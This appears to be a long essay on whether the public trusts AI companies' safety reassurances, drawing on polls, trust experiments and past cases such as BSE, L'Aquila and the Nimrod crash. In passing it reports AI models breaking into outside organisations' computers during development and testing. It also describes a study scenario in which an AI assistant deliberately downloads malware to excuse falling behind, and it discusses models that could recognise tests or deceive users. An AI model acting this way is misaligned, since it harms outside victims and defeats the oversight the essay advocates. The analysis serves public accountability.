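AI companies frighten and reassure people at the same time. In August Anthropic rated the risk from its misaligned models as low. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of an existential threat to humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Both can be right, since the rating covered existing models and Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. But many people suspect an ulterior motive when companies warn of danger. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, in which 43 percent said that the AI industry's proposed regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies and 9 percent said that they were mainly designed to protect the public.

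Shoppers could not see or taste BSE, but about half of American adults use chatbots and can form their own opinion of them. A year of good advice about recipes may build trust, though it is almost no evidence of whether a model would attack a stranger's computers. People may also trust a chatbot too little after it miscounts the guests at a wedding. In experiments described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy.

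Doctors could diagnose vCJD, and nobody disputed that an earthquake had struck L'Aquila. No comparable event would settle whether a company was right to call the risk of an AI catastrophe low, because even ten break-ins are consistent with a low risk of something far worse. The public will probably judge claims about catastrophic risk by smaller failures, which may be poor evidence about that risk.

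### Promises and estimates

When a safety claim turns out to be wrong, a company that made it without qualification should lose more trust than one that admitted it might be wrong. Batteux and colleagues found this pattern with their imaginary vaccine. But their participants read the whole announcement, while most people who hear about a company's risk report will get only a headline. If the headline leaves out the qualifications, those people should lose as much trust in the company as if it had made none.

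Researchers could test this cheaply. They would show one group a company's statement that its model is safe and another group an estimate with a range, and then tell both about the same break-in. The difference in the vaccine experiment was 0.34 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual 5 percent significance level, they would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.34² ≈ 136

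people in each group. If a study several times larger found no difference, the prediction would be wrong for AI.

### When a vague word becomes expensive

A vague claim should do little harm to trust in a company at first, because nobody can show that it was false. The company loses trust when the public settles on one meaning and discovers that the company meant another, as happened to British officials with the word "safe".

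The first half of this prediction fits the events of summer 2026. Google did not have to withdraw its promise of "manageable levels" of risk after three break-ins, but Anthropic had to withdraw a more specific explanation. A company that cares only about avoiding embarrassment would conclude from this that it should make vague claims.

The second half has the weakest support of any prediction here. It relies heavily on BSE, where the government's announcement in March 1996 made people ask on the same day what "safe" had meant. There may never be such a day for AI, and people may go on interpreting "low risk" differently. The experiments on trust are little help, because they last minutes and the predicted effect would take years. A pollster could ask people now how many serious incidents a year a "low-risk" model might cause, and ask again after the next large failure. If the answers were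 as varied as before, or if people who had expected no incidents did not accuse the company of dishonesty, we should drop the prediction.

### Does one failure taint every AI?

There is better evidence for spillover, the loss of trust in a whole group or technology after one member of it fails. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of state-funded care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap when they read about a false accusation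 of fraud.

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so part of the gap could reflect a general dislike of algorithms. To test this, the researchers told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, so the algorithms had very little in common. The rating of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. If the gap came from a general dislike of algorithms, it should have remained. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

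In another of the experiments, participants expected a second algorithm to fail (5.14) more than a second person (4.46) or a second brand (4.21). This suggests that OpenAI's rivals will suffer more if the public hears that "an AI escaped" than that "OpenAI was careless". A rival might try to protect itself by explaining how its own models differ, but that was hard in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all admitted to break-ins within a few months.

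*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) used a story closer to those incidents. An office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and badly disrupts its colleagues' work. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human, and its misdeed made participants think worse of all assistants of the same kind, to a similar degree in both cases.

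In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 participants rated how likely AIs and humans in general were to do things such as break the law, on a scale from 1 to 7. When Ezal was an AI, the rating for all AIs was 2.51 among people who read a harmless version of the story and 3.61 among those who read about the misdeed. When Ezal was human, the rating for all humans was about 4.1 in both versions. The researchers call this a double standard. But AIs started with a better reputation than humans, and even after the misdeed people thought them less likely to behave badly.

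Neither team measured trust in AI companies, and both asked their questions straight after the story. Longoni and colleagues came closest, with an experiment about a police department whose algorithm or employee had failed to prevent child abuse. Participants then rated their trust in a different department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. But the team attributed only 0.36 of that 1.5-point gap to participants expecting the second department to fail too. Much of the rest may be a preference for people in such a delicate job.

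It is less clear whether a company's failure would also damage trust in independent researchers. British doctors kept the public's trust after BSE, although some of them had called beef safe. In September 2026 a large majority of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). They would probably not want this if they had lost trust in outside testers. But outside testers depend on the companies for access, so suspicious people may not see them as independent.

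A pollster could have tested for spillover between companies in the last days of July, after OpenAI disclosed its break-in and before Anthropic disclosed its own. If trust in OpenAI had fallen while trust in Anthropic and in outside testers held steady, that would have counted against the prediction. By September, no large American developer's models were clearly free of incidents, so none could serve as a comparison.

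### Owning up

A company that promptly reports its own failure should lose less trust than one exposed by a journalist or a victim, because volunteering the failure is some evidence of honesty. During the summer, Anthropic disclosed its break-ins voluntarily, while Google disclosed its own after a newspaper asked. Comparing the two companies' reputations would prove little, since most people already had opinions about Google for other reasons.

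The main doubt is that a company may do best if nobody ever finds out. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Suppose a company loses an amount of trust D by confessing and a larger amount E if somebody else exposes it. Confessing is better for its reputation only if the chance of exposure is greater than D/E. If E is three times D, a company that thinks it has more than a two-in-three chance of keeping its secret protects its reputation better by staying quiet.

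Disclosing quickly can also make an account less accurate. Anthropic published its first account within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure and had to retract part of it in September, so the public received bad news twice. Researchers could run an experiment that describes the same incident to every participant and varies only who revealed it and when. The prediction would be wrong if people trusted a company no more when it disclosed the incident itself than when a newspaper exposed it.

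### Will people believe the next true reassurance?

People will reject some later safety claims that are correct, as some Scottish parents, with BSE in mind, rejected correct advice about the MMR vaccine. This could happen with the cryptography statement of December 2026. If the weaknesses really are no immediate threat, a customer who stops banking online because she no longer believes Anthropic or OpenAI will have to go to a branch without being any safer.

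People who distrust AI companies may well keep using their products. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. In the June survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots and 59 percent distrusted the companies, so at least 8 percent did both. People can find a product useful without believing the company's statements, and their disbelief may affect how they vote more than what they buy.

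To test the prediction, researchers could remind half the participants of the summer's incidents, then give everyone a true reassurance confirmed by outside auditors. The prediction would be wrong if both halves believed the reassurance equally.

### Did the summer of 2026 change people's minds?

If failed reassurances had already greatly reduced goodwill toward AI, polls from before and after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July should differ, but few pollsters asked the same question both before and after that date. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys with randomly recruited samples, all of which found more negative views than positive. The table combines the surveys' dates and samples with results from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Gallup (2026), Quinnipiac University (2026), Claims Journal,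 Reuters and Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

| Pollster and question | Before 21 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | 44% in April 2025; 55% on 19–23 March 2026 (1,397 adults) | 53% on 24–27 September (1,202 adults) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: is AI having a negative impact on society? | Below 39% in every poll since March | 36% in August; 39% on 17–20 September (1,277 adults) |
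| Pew Research Center: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? | 38% in December 2022; 52% in summer 2023; 50% in June 2025; 52% on 22–28 June 2026 (3,488 adults) | No poll |
| Gallup: does AI do more harm than good? | 40% in 2023; 31% in 2025; 39% on 4–11 May 2026 (3,270 adults) | No poll |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*: is AI bad for society? | No poll | 57% on 9–13 October (2,545 adults) |

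In the best comparison, from Quinnipiac, the share expecting more harm than good fell by two points. If each poll has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, the change between them has a margin of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a 7-point fall to a 3-point rise. The incidents could have had a small effect but not a large one, unless good news offset it.

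In the same two polls, opposition to a new local data centre rose from 65 to 72 percent, more than chance would easily explain. Claims Journal links that opposition to rising electricity prices, so the clearest change over the summer may reflect concern about power bills more than about safety.

The September poll for Reuters set a record, but by only 3 points over August, which is within the margin of error of nearly 4 points for a change between two polls of that size. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure. Pew published its 52 percent figure in September but finished its interviews in June, so the figure doesn't reflect opinion later in the summer. Pew's large rise came in the months after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and Gallup's more recent rise was complete by May.

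Wording can change poll results more than events do. In two Ipsos polls taken three weeks apart, 39 percent of respondents called AI's impact negative in September, and 57 percent called AI bad for society in October. The 18-point difference probably doesn't reflect an equally large change in opinion, because half the September respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in October chose "good" or "bad". Similarly, distrust did not necessarily rise 15 points between Pew's poll, in which 59 percent did not trust AI companies, and Quinnipiac's, in which 74 percent did not trust the companies' leaders.

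Even a clear rise in worry would not show that people had stopped believing reassurances, because they had other reasons to worry. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that in June, 53 percent feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work. Politics also mattered, at least by autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September, during an election campaign in which many candidates ran against AI.

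The companies' own warnings also make it harder to tell whether public worry about AI reflects distrust of them. In the September poll for Reuters, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development. Someone who became more worried that month may have trusted the companies enough to take their warnings seriously, or may have stopped believing anything they said, and would give a pollster the same answer in either case.

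American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that people in the surveyed countries became more optimistic about AI products between 2022 and 2025, though not in every country.

### Warnings can fail too

If AI has caused no catastrophe by 2036, people may remember Hubinger as wrong. A fair listener would barely change her mind about him. If she starts out 50 percent sure that his figure of 10 percent is right, and otherwise thinks there is no danger at all, ten quiet years should lower her confidence only to

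0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent.

If he had put the chance at 99 percent, the same ten years would lower it to about 1 percent. Overclaiming is therefore as risky for people who warn as for people who reassure. But few listeners will do this calculation, and many will remember only that a scientist said AI might kill everyone and it didn't. The record of false tornado alarms suggests this could make them slower to react to the next warning.

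There is little sign yet that people have tired of warnings. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In September 2026, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so these figures don't prove that concern rose, but most people are evidently still worried after three years without a catastrophe. Gallup's figures dipped between 2023 and 2025, perhaps because people tired of warnings, or perhaps because they tried chatbots and liked them. Pew's figures hardly moved over the same period.

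People can also mistake a useful warning for a false alarm. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. If a model released after such a delay harms nobody, its customers cannot tell whether the extra work made it safe or whether it was already safe.

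## How can a reassurance be made checkable?

When the BSE inquiry published its report in October 2000, Sir John Krebs, chairman of Britain's new Food Standards Agency, pledged that nobody would ever again keep vital information about food risks from the public. "When there is uncertainty and risk, we say so," he added, according to the trade news site Just Food. Other government advisory committees began to meet in public, which Stilgoe considers great progress.

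Open meetings would have helped in 1990, when officials cut the most alarming passages from an expert paper on beef. A reporter in the room could have heard that some offal still on sale might be infectious, and asked a minister about it. But a committee can publish all its papers and still conclude that there is "no significant risk", a claim nobody can test. Krebs's pledge is similarly hard to test, because he didn't define "vital" and outsiders can't list what an agency has kept from them.

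### What an earthquake forecast states

After the L'Aquila earthquake, Guido Bertolaso, who had wanted experts to calm the city, appointed Thomas Jordan's commission. Its members came from nine countries, according to the Dipartimento della Protezione Civile's *International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection*. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) recommended that authorities weigh the costs and benefits of acting, then set a probability threshold for each level of alert.

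A forecast gives the probability that an earthquake in a given magnitude range will strike a given area within a given time. For example, a seismologist might say there is a 2 percent chance of a magnitude 6 or stronger earthquake within 30 kilometres of L'Aquila in the next seven days. One quiet week proves very little about that forecast, but researchers can score a long series of such forecasts against what happened.

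A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster always puts the chance of a large earthquake in L'Aquila in a given week at its ordinary level, about 1 in 17,000, and another raises it to 2 percent after every medium-sized shock. A large earthquake follows one of 50 such shocks. The second forecaster scores about 0.02 points less than the first in each of the 49 quiet weeks, or 1 point in total, but ln(0.02 × 17,000), or about 5.8 points, more in the week of the earthquake. Her total is about 4.8 points higher, despite 49 apparent false alarms. An official who says "no danger" and means a probability of zero scores minus infinity when the earthquake comes, and no later forecast can make up the loss.

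Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology now calculates weekly earthquake probabilities from recent tremors. In 2017 Warner Marzocchi and colleagues reported that the institute's forecasts of the largest shocks in the Amatrice–Norcia earthquakes of 2016–17 had been reliable. But the method can't be used to warn of an earthquake that no tremors precede.

Even a good forecast can be hard to act on. Suppose that evacuating 70,000 people for a week costs €500 each, or €35 million, and would save 300 lives if the earthquake came. At a 2 percent chance of an earthquake, each evacuation would save six lives on average, at nearly €6 million per life. American regulators accept higher costs per life for safety rules. But after a few false alarms, many people would stop leaving. Advising people in fragile buildings to sleep elsewhere would be much cheaper. If the threshold for acting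 is set beforehand, a mayor can show that he followed a rule and didn't panic.

The trial gave experts a reason to say nothing. After the convictions in October 2012, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the Major Risks Commission, saying that nobody could give serious advice under such legal and media pressure. A published probability offers some protection, because a scientist who says "2 percent" has not promised safety.

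### The least impressive feat

AI researchers who say that dangerous machines are far away seldom give a probability or a date. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was a long way off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years.

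After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other chose Hector Levesque's puzzles about trophies and suitcases. Machines were then solving 50 to 60 percent of them, and he was confident they would not reach 80 or 90 percent.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay with about a year left on that prediction. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 71 percent in early 2019, roughly when the time ran out, so the researcher seems to have been right. Other models reached about 90 percent later that year. The public could see that his claim was correct and that it had very nearly failed, which would have been impossible if he had only said "AGI is a long way off".

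Yudkowsky concluded that experts who struggle to say what is impossible in two years can't know what is impossible in ten. This is a little too strong, since a meteorologist can know that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain next Tuesday. But she knows this from the records of many earlier years, and AI researchers have no such records for AGI.

Yudkowsky also doubted that any event would warn everybody at once. In a 1968 experiment, smoke poured into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers watch one another in the same way, and that they would always be able to argue that an impressive result was easier than it looked.

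### Etzioni's canaries

*New article from Oren Etzioni* records that in February 2020 Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to name such warnings in *MIT Technology Review*. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air, and attached them to a reassurance. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, which reprints his article with a critic's comments, shows him writing that until the canaries started dying, Andrew Ng was "entirely correct" to compare worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

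One of Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, was a machine that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do, and it couldn't answer. Any leading chatbot can now help him, so this warning sign has appeared.

The second was the self-driving car, for which Etzioni required "human-level driving." Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but he didn't specify whether a car had to match people everywhere or only on the streets where it operates. The third was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. Chatbots can do parts of this job, but people still do most of it.

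Etzioni's last canary, or warning sign, was a machine that could formulate its own learning problems, as a teenager does when she decides to practise parallel parking. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but this doesn't show how often a model, rather than a person, chose the problem. I would say that one warning sign has appeared, two have partly appeared, and the self-driving car is in dispute. Under Etzioni's own rule, his endorsement of Ng stopped applying when the first sign appeared, probably by 2023.

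He also promised that people would then have "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on red lines. His critic replied that the preparation could take many years, and compared the plan to funding disease control only after an epidemic has started. Nobody can yet say whether the time was ample. But nobody discovered until August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January 2026, and an off-switch is little use during such a delay because people don't know they need it.

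Developers can also aim for a canary, the milestone meant to serve as an early warning. Levesque's puzzles have a fixed format, so a model could learn to solve them without gaining common sense. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes choosing milestones by asking experts to map which abilities would lead to which others. An ability that leads to many others should give a better warning than one that leads to few.

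### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. In a good safety case, a critic can see which claim to attack. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment, which makes eight claims, has much the same form.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the lawyer who investigated the crash, explains that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with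 the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). Haddon-Cave found that the safety case missed the main dangers. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. British officials had similarly taken reassurance from two centuries of people eating mutton. People who already believe a system is safe will tend to treat writing its safety case as paperwork. The result may do more harm than having no safety case, because everyone else assumes that somebody has checked. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and wanted to call them "risk cases" instead.

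### Outsiders inside the companies

QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that hiring an independent adviser isn't enough. The adviser also has to see the evidence and be free to object to it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic therefore wants outside evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October the company brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them access to internal tools, but that it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

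Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to give outside evaluators early access. In the past, evaluators mainly tested the finished model shortly before release. That would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development.

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". The company's programme, which began in November with four outside groups, is narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI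 replied that it expects to deepen the access over time and that the industry has no standards for such work yet.

Apollo won the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI's restrictions might leave it unable to reach a finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo had not had that right, the public might have taken an evaluator's "we found nothing" as good news.

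The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too close to the companies. Some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, it shares a research centre with some of those employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has still published criticism that Anthropic probably did not welcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges is right that METR has none of a bank supervisor's legal power.

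Amodei's proposals of November 2026, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), would supply some of that power. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the law would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

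An earlier Anthropic proposal would also have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, to stop a company from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A law still needs clear terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can enforce the framework OpenAI proposed in June depends on its definitions. Under that framework, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Amodei's plan is stronger because it includes the power to block a release, but somebody would have to decide what "unacceptable" means, as with Kenneth Calman's definition of "safe".

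### Rewriting "very small"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He was expressing a hope, not rating a model, but a worried reader could easily take comfort from it. Like the promise in BCS's open letter, his statement holds only if people make the right choices.

A company could replace part of that sentence with a statement like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

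> We estimate a 10 percent chance that one of our models will break into an outside organization's computers during our testing in 2027. Our staff's estimates ranged from 4 to 25 percent. An outside evaluator hid 100 simulated attacks in our records, and our monitors found 97. We will withdraw this estimate and publish our reasons if the evaluator confirms a real break-in or our monitors miss more than 5 in 100 hidden attacks.

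Claiming a 10 percent chance of a break-in next year is ambitious, even though it sounds worse than "very small". Anthropic found four break-ins in its own tests. If a company averaged four a year, and they happened independently, the chance of at least one next year would be 1 − e^−4, or 98 percent. To bring that down to 10 percent, the company would have to make break-ins about 38 times rarer.

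If the company estimates a 10 percent chance of a break-in and one occurs, the estimate could still be right. But a break-in would be five times as likely if the true chance were 50 percent, so the company should at least withdraw the figure and reassess it. The public could judge the company better if the company made 20 such estimates about unrelated harms. If each harm had a 10 percent chance, about two would occur on average, and there would be only about a 4 percent chance of five or more.

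The 10 percent figure may suggest more knowledge than the staff have. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey of 352 researchers. Some estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do every *task*. The first group's forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years, and the second's gave the same chance within 44. A newspaper that printed only one of those forecasts would have made the researchers seem much more certain than they were. The company should therefore publish the range of its staff's estimates, and the evidence for them, alongside the figure.

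The company could also meet its target without making anyone safer. The statement covers only the company's own tests, so the company could move the riskiest ones to a contractor. Its lawyers may also advise it not to publish a figure, since a victim's lawyer could quote the 10 percent in court. A law that required every developer to publish such estimates would remove the advantage of staying silent, but developers would still be tempted to choose easy targets.

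The statement's greatest weakness is that it leaves out most of what people fear. Break-ins are only a proxy for alignment, and a model that never breaks into anything in 2027 might still deceive its users in a situation that nobody has tested.

### When nobody knows

"We do not know" is the only accurate answer when the evidence would look much the same whether the danger was large or small. This was true of vCJD in 1990 because the disease took so long to appear. It is true today of the risk from a much more capable model that could reliably recognize every test. A company can describe its precautions against that risk, but it has no basis for calling the risk low.

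Saying "we don't know" can also be an evasion. Scientists in L'Aquila did not know whether a large earthquake was coming, but by Jordan's figures they could have told people that the chance had risen at least a hundredfold. Someone who says "we don't know" should also say what she does know and what people can do in the meantime.

Stilgoe quotes a British agriculture official who privately told his boss, "we do not know whether it can be passed to humans", and called this the most worrying aspect of BSE. Ministers could have published that sentence in November 1989 alongside the ban on cattle offal.
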